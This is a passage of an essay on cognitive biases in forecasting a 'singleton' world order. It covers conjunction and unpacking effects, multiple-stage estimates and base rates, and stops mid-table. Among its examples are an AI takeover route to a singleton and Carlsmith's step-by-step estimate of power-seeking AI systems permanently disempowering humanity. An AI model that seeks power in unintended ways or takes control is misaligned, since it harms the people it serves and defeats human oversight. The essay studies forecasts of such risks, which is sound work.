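# Biases in reasoning about a future singleton, and how to control them in historical analysis and formal models

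## What a singleton is, and how bias can be detected when the outcome is unknown

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. A world government would be one example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and used it to discuss the long-run future of humanity. No singleton has ever existed, and writers on the subject disagree about whether one will form, how long it would last and whether anyone should want it. Their forecasts may take centuries to check, so mistakes can go unnoticed for generations unless people find them in the reasoning itself.

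### Bostrom's definition and its neighbors

According to Bostrom, the top-level agency can stop any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A world government would therefore not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were close enough to interfere with it. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

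The agency need not be a government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Another is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code tells its followers to favor other followers. Once enough people live by it and can tell who complies, outsiders have a selfish reason to join. If the code then produced coordinated, goal-directed behavior across world society, that society would be a singleton without a ruler. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, a singleton must behave roughly like a coherent agent. It can still contain great variety, as a liberal democracy does. All of Bostrom's examples could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

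A world state is a narrower idea than a singleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes world government as all humankind united under one political authority. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) defines a world state more exactly, as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. Such a state would be a singleton if it could also hold off every challenger. A machine or a moral code could be a singleton without being a state.

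A hegemon is a state much stronger than any other. Other states keep their own armies and make their own final decisions, and they may form alliances against the hegemon or outgrow it. Size alone does not make a hegemon a singleton. Bostrom describes an agency becoming a singleton by gaining a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules) and using it to keep everyone else from catching up.

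Global governance is looser still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter uses the term to mean collective regulation without coercion, in which the courts, regulators and legislators of different states work together through networks, with no agency above the rest. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) similarly distinguishes scholars who envision a formal world state from those who argue for a much looser system. The distinction matters for forecasting because some theorists hold that a world government already exists or is emerging from global capitalism. Anyone who predicts "world government" without defining it can later claim that the existing networks fulfilled the prediction.

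### The singleton hypothesis and five separate claims

The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. One reason he gives is that people have organized themselves at ever higher levels, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation-states and international bodies, and he thinks extrapolating this trend points to a singleton. Another is that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and artificial intelligence might make central control easier, and a technological breakthrough might give one agency a decisive lead. He also argues that support for a singleton could grow if only a singleton can solve certain coordination problems and those problems become more pressing. A catastrophe could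 speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

These reasons differ in strength. The trend is evidence about the past, and what it implies about the future depends on how one extrapolates. The technologies are possibilities, and Bostrom notes that one of them, cryptography, could make some centralized singletons harder to form if it were widely used. Demand gives people a motive to build a singleton but not the means, and he grants that enlightened resistance could make one less likely if the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. He does not say how much weight each reason carries, so a reader cannot tell how much less confident Bostrom should be if one of them fails.

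The hypothesis itself is only one of five claims that discussions of the subject often run together.

| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| A singleton will form | Its formation would confirm the claim. With no deadline, no date can refute it. |
| It will form by a certain time | The passing of the date |
| It will form by a certain route | The history of its formation, if it forms |
| It will last | Its collapse would refute the claim. No finite period proves permanence. |
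| It will be good | Knowledge of its effects, together with a view about what is valuable |

Older arguments about political union show how independently people can answer the questions of whether a union will form, by what route, how long it will last and whether it will do more good than harm. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, commenting in 1756 on a plan for a federation of European states, wrote that it would last forever if it existed for a single day. But he also thought that the princes would never agree to it, and that the revolution needed to create it might do more harm than the federation could ever prevent. Immanuel Kant expected a universal monarchy to become a soulless despotism and then fall into anarchy. James Burnham, a twentieth-century political theorist, claimed that a world state could arise only through imperial conquest.

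Bostrom also treats these claims separately. In his view, a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and it *might* be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. The danger he sees is a singleton that is both bad and permanent. When a single state adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and better-run neighbors can serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbors, so these remedies would be unavailable. But the fact that permanence would make a bad singleton terrible is not evidence that a singleton would be permanent or that it would be bad.

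### What counts as bias

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, Kelly (2022) argues that objectionable biases involve systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. This account is stricter than ordinary usage, in which people call a view biased when they mean little more than that they dislike it. It also applies to things without minds. In an example that accompanies the book, a biased coin departs systematically from the standard of a fair coin, which is as likely to land heads as tails. For a forecast, the relevant standards are the evidence and the rules of probability.

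The word "systematic" separates bias from random error. Suppose that a singleton does form in some year *t*, and that many people forecast the year, each giving a value *x*. Their average squared error has two parts:

average of (*x* − *t*)² = (average of *x* − *t*)² + variance of *x*

The variance measures how far the forecasts scatter around their average. This is random error, and pooling many independent forecasts reduces its effect. The other part is the square of the bias, where the bias is the distance between the average forecast and the truth. Adding a thousand forecasters with the same habit of thought does not reduce it. We can calculate the variance from the forecasts alone, but calculating the bias also requires *t*, which nobody knows. A close consensus on the date of a singleton is therefore no evidence that the consensus is unbiased.

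Ignorance is different from bias. A forecaster who lacks evidence, knows it, and gives a range of a thousand years has reasoned well with little to go on. A difference in values is not a bias either. Two people may agree on everything a world government would do about war, crime and dissent, and still disagree about whether it would be good, because one of them values liberty more. Their values cause bias when they influence their estimates of the facts.

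*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of bias. A cognitive bias is a systematic gap between the answer a person gives and the answer a formal rule gives. A motivational bias occurs when the desirability or undesirability of an outcome influences a judgment, with or without the person's knowledge. Someone might overrate conquest as a route to a singleton because empires come easily to mind, or because they dread being conquered. Both biases could produce the same estimate, but they would need different corrections. The paper classifies some cognitive biases as easy to correct, since people who see the logic of probability usually accept that they made a mistake. It classifies every motivational bias in decision and risk analysis as hard to correct.

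### Why ordinary feedback is missing

People normally discover their biases by finding out that they were wrong. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a 2008 survey by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa that shows how much this helps. Subjects estimated quantities such as US egg production by giving ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2 percent of the time, but it did so 34 percent of the time. The experimenters then scored the answers, explained at length how stated confidence should match the rate of being right, and set new questions, on which the failure rate was 19 percent. Feedback and training on questions with known answers had removed nearly half of the failures, but the rate was still more than nine times what it should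 have been.

Forecasters of a singleton lack even this. They have no completed case to learn from. Past empires controlled only parts of the Earth, and people dispute whether they resemble a singleton in the ways that matter. The event is also unique, and testing stated probabilities takes many forecasts. If someone gives a singleton a 60 percent chance and one forms, that outcome cannot show whether 60 was a better estimate than 40 or 95. The forecast dates are also so distant that the forecasters will be dead by the time the outcome is known.

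Shorter-term forecasts can partly fill the gap. Bostrom connects the spread of surveillance and cryptography to the likelihood of a singleton, and predictions about either could be checked within a few years. A good record on those predictions would show skill in forecasting technology, but it would leave the link between surveillance and a singleton untested.

We can still find fault with a forecast before its date arrives. Yudkowsky recalls once claiming a 90 percent chance that artificial intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. By 2008, with 17 years of that window left, he considered the claim gibberish, because he could no longer see where he had got the numbers or how anyone could be so precise about such a question.

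His survey was an early systematic attempt to list the biases that could distort judgments about global catastrophe. The biases range from availability, judging an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind, to bystander apathy, the tendency of people in groups to leave an emergency to others. Almost all of the evidence comes from general psychology because, as he wrote, there was not yet an experimental literature on how people think about existential risks. Applying his list to singletons requires a further inference, since a student guessing at egg production is in a different position from a scholar who has spent years on world order. Several of the studies in the survey found similar failures among experts, but none of them tested forecasts of a world order.

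### Four signs that do not require the outcome

Forecasts themselves can show some signs of bias. Probabilities may contradict one another, answers may change with irrelevant differences in wording, forecasts may follow the forecaster's preferences, and conclusions may depend on arbitrary choices in the analysis.

The rules of probability supply the most exact check. Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. At the Second International Congress on Forecasting, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Russian invasion of Poland *and* such a suspension. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, though its question described the less probable event. No single analyst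 had contradicted himself, since each saw one version; the incoherence appears only when one compares the groups. For a singleton the check can use the separate claims:

P(forms, lasts and is good) = P(forms) × P(lasts, if it forms) × P(is good, if it forms and lasts)

Someone who puts the three factors at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 is implying a probability of 0.15 for a good and lasting singleton. If they elsewhere give that outcome a 40 percent chance, at least one of their numbers is wrong. We can't tell from the contradiction which one, and an arithmetic slip could cause it as easily as a bias. Consistency proves even less, because a person certain that a singleton will form by 2100 and a person certain that none ever will can both have flawless arithmetic.

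Another test for bias is to reword a question without changing the facts it describes, since the answers should stay the same. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how strongly they supported buying safety equipment for an airport, on a scale from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 when the equipment would save 150 lives and 13.6 when it would save 98 percent of 150 lives, or 147. The proposed explanation is that 98 percent sounds close to perfect, while 150 lives has no obvious maximum to be compared with. A study of singleton forecasts could ask half of a panel for the chance that a singleton will have formed by 2300 and the other half for the chance that none will have formed. Apart from sampling noise, the two averages should add up to 100 percent. If they don't, the wording may have biased the answers, but respondents may also have understood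 the questions differently. For instance, "singleton" and "world government" are not synonyms, so a forecaster can reasonably give them different probabilities. A gap between two answers also doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

People's hopes can also influence what they expect. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people for a realistic best guess about their own future tasks and for a hoped-for best case, and, as Yudkowsky reports, the two sets of predictions were indistinguishable. A similar bias about singletons would produce a literature in which those who want a singleton expect one and those who fear it consider it impossible. But this pattern also has innocent explanations. A writer may first conclude that a singleton is coming and then come to accept it. The same fact may also be a good reason both to want a singleton and to expect one. If arms races are deadly, that is a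 reason to want a singleton and, on Bostrom's argument about demand, some reason to expect one. Selection may also play a role. Bostrom (2009) suggests in *The Future of Humanity* that publication bias may lie behind the alarming published estimates of existential risk, because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. Writers on singletons may select themselves in the same way, even if none of them has distorted the evidence.

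Arbitrary choices of method also have detectable effects. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that divide a failure into its possible causes, and ask experts for the probability of each branch. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list a "splitting bias" in these judgments: the way an analyst prunes the tree affects the probabilities people give the remaining branches. A forecaster of singletons could have the same problem after listing conquest, treaty and artificial intelligence as routes and grouping the rest as "other." Splitting "other" into five named routes should not change the total probability of a singleton. If it does, part of the forecast came from the layout of the diagram. Analysts who extrapolate from past states face larger choices of this kind, such as whether to measure a state by its area or its population. Yet a choice that looks arbitrary to a critic may have a good reason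 behind it. When several methods are equally defensible, their disagreement may reflect real uncertainty about the world, and an analyst who reports all the results isn't hiding anything. Methods that agree may also share a false assumption, which could happen with formal models that all assume permanence.

People who look for these signs also have views on the subject. Kelly emphasizes that what people believe about a topic affects whom they consider biased about it. A reader who thinks a singleton is inevitable will find wishful thinking mainly among doubters, and the doubters will find it mainly among people who share that reader's view. Yudkowsky warns that knowing about biases can make people reason worse if they look for them only in their opponents, and he advises critics to establish factual errors before turning to psychology. In a dispute about singletons, those errors have to be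 in the premises, such as a misread historical record or a model whose equations do not yield the result its author claims.

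## Detailed scenarios and misjudged probabilities

Most forecasts of a singleton describe how it would arise. In one account, a laboratory builds a superintelligent machine and uses it to disarm every rival. In another, a nuclear war frightens the survivors into forming a world federation. These accounts help readers see that an outcome is possible, but they also affect how probable it seems. A plausible cause can make a narrow scenario seem more probable than the broader event that contains it, while a long list of necessary steps can make an outcome seem less probable than it is.

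### The conjunction fallacy

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman named Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 percent chose the second description. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students judged how well each description fit Linda and reported the fit as a probability.

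The error was hard to remove. When the experimenters asked another group which description they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent still chose the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the error on a version with rating scales. Experts also made it in their own field. Internists ranked the likelihood of symptoms in a patient with a blood clot in the lung and in similar cases. On average across the cases, 91 percent of them ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

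The experiment closest to forecasts of world order is Tversky and Kahneman's study of 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The analysts gave a suspension of US–Soviet relations an average probability of 0.14 percent by itself and 0.47 percent when the question added an invasion of Poland, more than three times as much. Both averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers. The analysts gave a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22 percent by itself and 0.36 percent when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

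Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group of analysts saw only one of the two statements, so nothing prompted them to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion."

A longer description seems to be more persuasive when it includes a cause. In another problem, 58 percent of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29 percent. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of the two occurring together. A forecast that an arms race between the United States and China will end in a machine takeover could gain credibility in the same way. A reader may agree that such a race would make a takeover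 likely but forget to allow for the chance that the race never happens.

The researchers designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the error rates do not show how common such errors are elsewhere. Detail is also not a defect in itself, because a specific forecast is more useful than a vague one if it turns out to be right.

People make some of these errors less often when they estimate counts instead of percentages. In one version of the heart-attack problem, 65 percent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When students estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 percent made the error, and only 11 percent did when they also estimated the number of men over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that frequency formats make many such biases disappear. In *Gigerenzer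 versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins sympathizes with Gigerenzer's research program but much less with his wish to tear down the earlier findings. However, a pre-registered replication with 1,032 participants still found the conjunction effect in frequency estimates for the Linda problem.

A survey about singletons could use this format by asking people to picture 100 worlds like ours. In how many does a world state form by 2200, and in how many does one form by 2200 after a nuclear war? The wording makes it clear that the second group of worlds is part of the first, though it doesn't show how large either group is.

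### Imagined outcomes and good stories

Imagining an outcome can make people judge it more probable. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one, and the same was true for Ford. Earlier studies had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, presumably because the explanation supplies causes. Carroll proposed the simpler mechanism of availability, in which an event that people have just imagined comes to mind more easily. Someone who spends years working out how a singleton might form does a great deal of imagining and explaining, so the same effects could raise their estimate of its probability. But a scholar can also deliberately imagine the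 alternatives, whereas the students knew of only two candidates and had a few minutes.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described a related problem, which he called good-story bias. Much of what people hear about the future comes from novels and films, so scenarios that make good stories feel familiar and therefore realistic. He observed that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, though this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. In reasoning about singletons, the bias would make tyrants and rebellious machines seem more likely relative to a slow transfer of powers to international agencies, or to a future in which some two hundred states persist for another five centuries. Bostrom offered this as a reason to distrust intuition and did not test it. A test would have to compare forecasts by people exposed to different stories,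 and allow for the possibility that people choose stories that match what they already expect.

### Unpacking an event into its routes

The conjunction fallacy concerns a scenario with too much detail. A related effect appears when someone lists several scenarios that lead to the same result. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the basic formula. If a person must choose between hypotheses A and B, the judged probability of A is

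P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where *s* is the support, or strength of evidence, that each description brings to mind. Suppose that A covers two possibilities, A₁ and A₂. The theory then assumes

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The first inequality means that naming the possibilities, or "unpacking" the event, can add support. The second means that judging each possibility separately can add still more. In probability theory, however, if A₁ and A₂ cannot both happen, the probability of A is exactly the sum of their probabilities.

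Doctors showed both effects in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995). Fifty-nine hospital physicians considered the case of a woman with abdominal pain. One group assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above," and gave the last category 50 percent. The other group's list also named three diagnoses that the first list had left under "none of the above." This group gave those three diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" a combined 69 percent, and gave gastroenteritis 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

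In another experiment, 52 expert physicians considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in the hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. The average estimates added up to 164 percent. When medical students considered only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99 percent. So if half of a panel estimated the probability that a singleton will form and the other half the probability that it won't, their averages could add up to 100 percent even if unpacking the two outcomes into specific scenarios would change both.

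More information can make the inflation worse. Brenner and Koehler describe an experiment with five murder suspects, in which the separate probabilities of guilt added up to more when the case file contained more evidence against every suspect. The same could happen as the literature on singletons grows. A new book about treaties and another about artificial intelligence might each strengthen the case for one route to a singleton, and a reader who judged the routes separately could end up with too high a total.

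Later work found exceptions to the rule that unpacking an event raises its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples had no effect and that naming atypical ones lowered the judgment. For instance, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from disease. If a question named an alien invasion and a self-enforcing moral code as example routes to a singleton, people might likewise judge a singleton less probable. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, report conditions in which people's probabilities for separate possibilities add up to less than 100 percent. They trace both kinds of error partly to differences in how people gather supporting evidence.

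A forecaster who lists the routes to a singleton may raise their estimate of its total probability, while a reader who sees a column of small percentages may conclude that a singleton is improbable. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, examined a finding that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every pathway to it, and suspected that some participants misunderstood the numbers. Still, the basic unpacking effect continues to appear in new settings. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) calls it robust and reports that unpacking raised people's estimates of the carbon dioxide emissions from travel.

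### Reconciling the answers for a world state

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 10 percent chance that a world state will form by 2200. On another day, the same person judges four routes separately and gives 6 percent to a treaty, 5 percent to a gradual transfer of powers, 5 percent to a takeover using artificial intelligence, and 4 percent to conquest. If the forecaster assigns every possible world state to exactly one of these routes, the probability of a world state must equal the sum, 20 percent, which contradicts the first estimate.

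The contradiction depends on that condition. If the routes could overlap, as when a conqueror forces the remaining states to sign a treaty, the sum would count some futures twice, and a total of 10 percent would be consistent with the separate estimates. If the list left out a route, the total should be more than 20 percent. A forecaster should therefore settle what the categories include before looking for a bias.

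The forecaster should not simply replace 10 percent with 20, because the original estimate unpacked the world state but left its alternative as a single item, "no world state," with a probability of 90 percent. Support theory predicts that this comparison will favor the world state. Tversky and Kahneman also note that scenarios bias judgment toward outcomes reached through a sequence of likely steps, and against equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. The absence of a world state is an outcome of the second kind. So the forecaster should also list the ways the world could remain divided and judge each one separately.

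| What has happened by 2200 | Judged separately | Scaled to total 100% |
|---|---:|---:|
| World state by treaty | 6% | 4.8% |
| World state by gradual transfer of powers | 5% | 4% |
| World state by takeover using AI | 5% | 4% |
| World state by conquest | 4% | 3.2% |
| No world state: great powers deter one another | 35% | 28% |
| No world state: regional unions share power | 30% | 24% |
| No world state: sovereign states accept more common rules | 25% | 20% |
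| No world state: collapse or fragmentation | 15% | 12% |

The separate answers add up to 125 percent. Dividing each by 1.25 brings the total to 100 percent and gives a world state a probability of 16 percent. If the forecaster had unpacked only the world state before scaling the answers, its probability would have been 20/(20 + 90), or about 18 percent.

The 16 percent is only a starting point, because scaling assumes that the forecaster inflated every answer in the same proportion. Brenner and Koehler give reasons to doubt this. In the research they review, people discount the alternatives more heavily when the possibility they are judging is strong. The forecaster should also ask why the total rose. Redelmeier and colleagues distinguish between reminding people of something they had forgotten and drawing their attention to something they already knew. If the forecaster had never considered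 a gradual transfer of powers, the original 10 percent was too low and should rise. But if the forecaster had already considered all four routes, seeing them in a list is no reason to change the estimate.

A list with equal numbers of scenarios on each side can still bias a forecast, because people who know little about a question tend to start by giving each category an equal share. When asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week, they may start from one in two if they think of Sunday or not Sunday, or from one in seven if they think of the seven days. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a large replication of research on this effect, found it in several of the original scenarios but no consistent support for it in others, and concluded that it depends on context more than expected. Listing four routes to a world state and four ways to avoid one might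 therefore pull an uncertain forecaster toward 50 percent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking an outcome into steps can also produce an estimate that is far too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. An analyst lists many things that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies. For the same six steps, a probability of 50 percent each gives 1.6 percent overall, 80 percent gives 26 percent, and 90 percent gives 53 percent. Each of these step probabilities can look reasonable by itself.

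Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from the 2016 US presidential election. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a probability of about 50 percent and arrived at roughly 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination, though this doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. The method had several weaknesses that don't depend on the result.

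One is the treatment of dependence. The correct formula for a chain of steps is

P(all steps) = P(1) × P(2, if 1 happens) × P(3, if 1 and 2 happen) × …

Suppose that a world state requires the United States, China and India to give up their independent armies, and that each has a 50 percent chance of doing so by some date. If the decisions were independent, the chance that all three disarm would be 12.5 percent. But if one great power had already agreed, the world would be very different from ours, and the others might be much more willing. If the first has a 50 percent chance of disarming, the second an 80 percent chance given that the first does, and the third a 90 percent chance given that both do, the chance that all three disarm is 36 percent. Dependence can also lower the probability, because a country might keep its army when its rivals give theirs up.

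People find such conditional judgments hard because they have to imagine having been wrong. Someone who thinks the first three steps are improbable must suppose that all three have happened, then ask what that would show about their understanding of world politics. It is easier to keep judging every step by what they believe now.

People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100 percent. If six steps each have a true conditional probability of 99 percent, the chance of completing all six is 94 percent. An analyst who cautiously writes 85 percent for each step will get 38 percent.

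The chain may also leave out other routes. Suppose an analyst thinks a treaty needs six steps and gives it a 1.6 percent chance of completing them all. That is the probability of a world state through that treaty, and the total probability must also include conquest, gradual integration and any other route. The treaty could also succeed without a step the analyst thought essential.

Multiplying probabilities is still a valid method, since some outcomes do require many uncertain things to go right. A critic who thinks an estimate is too low has to identify a conditional probability that is too low, a missing route to the outcome, or an unnecessary step, and can't dismiss the estimate just because it involves many steps.

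### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used such a chain to estimate the risk that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps had occurred.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---:|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act strategically and have advanced capabilities | 65% |
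| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

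The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith's outcome differs from a singleton, because many AI systems could disempower humanity without forming a single agency. But a forecast of a singleton would have the same structure. It avoids the simplest version of the fallacy by making the probabilities conditional, and it lets readers see exactly where they disagree.

The total is still sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising the two estimates of 40 percent to 57 percent would double it to about 10 percent, and few people can explain why they chose one of those numbers over the other. In 2022, Carlsmith wrote that his own estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He may have changed his mind about the evidence, so the revision does not show that the multiple-stage fallacy had lowered his first figure. Reviewers who worked through the same steps reached widely different totals.

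A forecaster can test a chain like this by judging some of its steps as a single claim. Carlsmith's first two steps imply a 52 percent chance that the systems will be feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build them. If he directly judged that combined claim to be 70 percent likely, he would have an inconsistency to investigate. He could also estimate the probability of the whole outcome before dividing it into steps. A vivid story might have influenced that estimate, so it would not necessarily be better than the product of the steps' probabilities, but a large gap between the two would show that the method was affecting the answer.

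### Probability training and reference classes

The best evidence that training can improve forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. From 2011, the team competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training. A scenario course taught people to construct scenarios carefully, consider more possibilities and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100 percent. A probability course taught them to use reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The probability course improved accuracy more than the scenario course.

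In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured the effects of training on accuracy over four years of the tournament. They used the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Training of less than an hour improved scores modestly, by 6 to 11 percent compared with no training. A forecaster with a score of 0.20 would improve to about 0.18 or 0.19. Forecasters were randomly assigned to training, so it is unlikely that the trained ones were simply better to begin with.

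The tournament questions were about events such as elections and conflicts, and most were resolved within a year or so, so we can't infer from the results whether training improves forecasts for 2200. Training could plausibly help people avoid probabilities that don't add up correctly, because the arithmetic is the same however distant the forecast. It is less clear that training would help them find a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a reference class of similar past cases.

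Reference-class forecasting starts with similar past cases and only then considers how the new one differs. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, give the example of a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years. The past cases gave a better forecast than the team's own plan, partly because nobody could have listed in advance everything that would go wrong.

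A singleton has no such record. One could treat each past year as a trial and count the years in which a world state formed, which is zero. A common rule for this situation, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes that the yearly chance is constant and that, before seeing any evidence, every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. After *n* years without the event, the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* years is

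P = m / (n + m + 1)

From 2026 to 2200, *m* is 174. The answer then depends on when the count begins.

| Start of the record | Years without a world state | Chance of one by 2200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The first states, around 3000 BCE | about 5,025 | 3% |
| The first voyage around the world, completed in 1522 | 504 | 26% |
| The founding of the United Nations, 1945 | 81 | 68% |

The long record contains the most evidence, but for most of that time no ruler could have governed the whole Earth or even known its extent. The record since 1945 comes from a world more like ours, but it is so short that the result depends largely on the initial assumption. With no record at all, the rule would give 99 percent.

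A forecaster could also take regional systems of competing states as the reference class and ask how often one state absorbed the rest, as Qin did in China in 221 BCE. That base rate would be well above zero, though Qin, unlike a world state, still had neighbors. Another class is past predictions that a world government was near, all of which have failed so far. For a machine singleton, these governments may all be irrelevant, and the closest cases might be inventions that gave one side a large military advantage. A forecaster using base rates should therefore calculate them for several of these classes, explain why some deserve more weight, and report how much the result changes with the weights.

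## Treating a world order as a single mind

Forecasters can easily assume that the single agency in Bostrom's definition of a singleton would be one mind with one plan. People already make this mistake about existing governments, even though governments are much easier to study than a future world order.

### Seeing one plan behind many decisions

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), describes a common tendency to see other governments' behavior as more centralized, planned and coordinated than it is. His earlier article, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), suggests a reason. Outsiders rarely know how another government reached a decision, so they look for a rational purpose behind the finished policy, although they know that this kind of explanation would not fit their own government. They therefore underestimate how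 much of the policy came from bargaining, misunderstandings or subordinates who ignored their instructions. Jervis's extreme example was the Soviet leadership, which seemed to believe that nothing happened by accident.

The Cuban missile crisis shows in two ways how dangerous it can be to treat a state as a single mind. On October 27, 1962, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Some of President Kennedy's advisers took this as a deliberate escalation by Moscow, but Soviet officers in Cuba had given the order without Moscow's approval. The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

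People make the same mistake about recent history. In the 1980s, Deng Xiaoping had to bargain with other Chinese party elders, including Chen Yun, who wanted slower market reforms. Yet most casual observers think Deng made every important decision in China in that decade, the host Justin Kempf said in an interview with the political scientist Minxin Pei for the Kellogg Institute.

Such cases show that the misperception occurs, but not how often. Leaders sometimes make the opposite mistake. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Stalin at first suspected that German generals had acted without Hitler's approval.

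This bias overestimates how unified a world order is, whereas anthropomorphism attributes human traits to things that aren't human. Expecting a superintelligent machine to be proud or vengeful is anthropomorphism, even if the machine does have a single goal. Someone who thinks a world parliament would follow one secret plan has overestimated its unity, even though all its members are human.

The bias also differs from the unitary-actor assumption in international relations theory. Many theorists treat a state as one decision-maker with one set of preferences, for instance when they use game theory to study an arms race. They know that ministries, parties and generals disagree, but leave out those disagreements to keep the model simple. This is reasonable when the disagreements have little effect on the result. But whether a singleton would last depends partly on whether its members would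 turn against one another, and modeling it as one actor rules out that possibility by assumption.

### How "single agency" changes its meaning

Bostrom uses "agency" so broadly that a singleton needs neither a ruler nor a central plan. In one of his examples, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. Those shared values, together with everyone who holds them, would count as an agency and form a singleton. In another, the inhabitants of a singleton or their elected representatives decide what it does.

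An argument can begin with this broad meaning and end with a much narrower one, as in the following example, which is not Bostrom's.

| Step | What "agency" means here |
|---|---|
| 1. Advanced cultures will come to share the same basic values. | The word is not yet needed |
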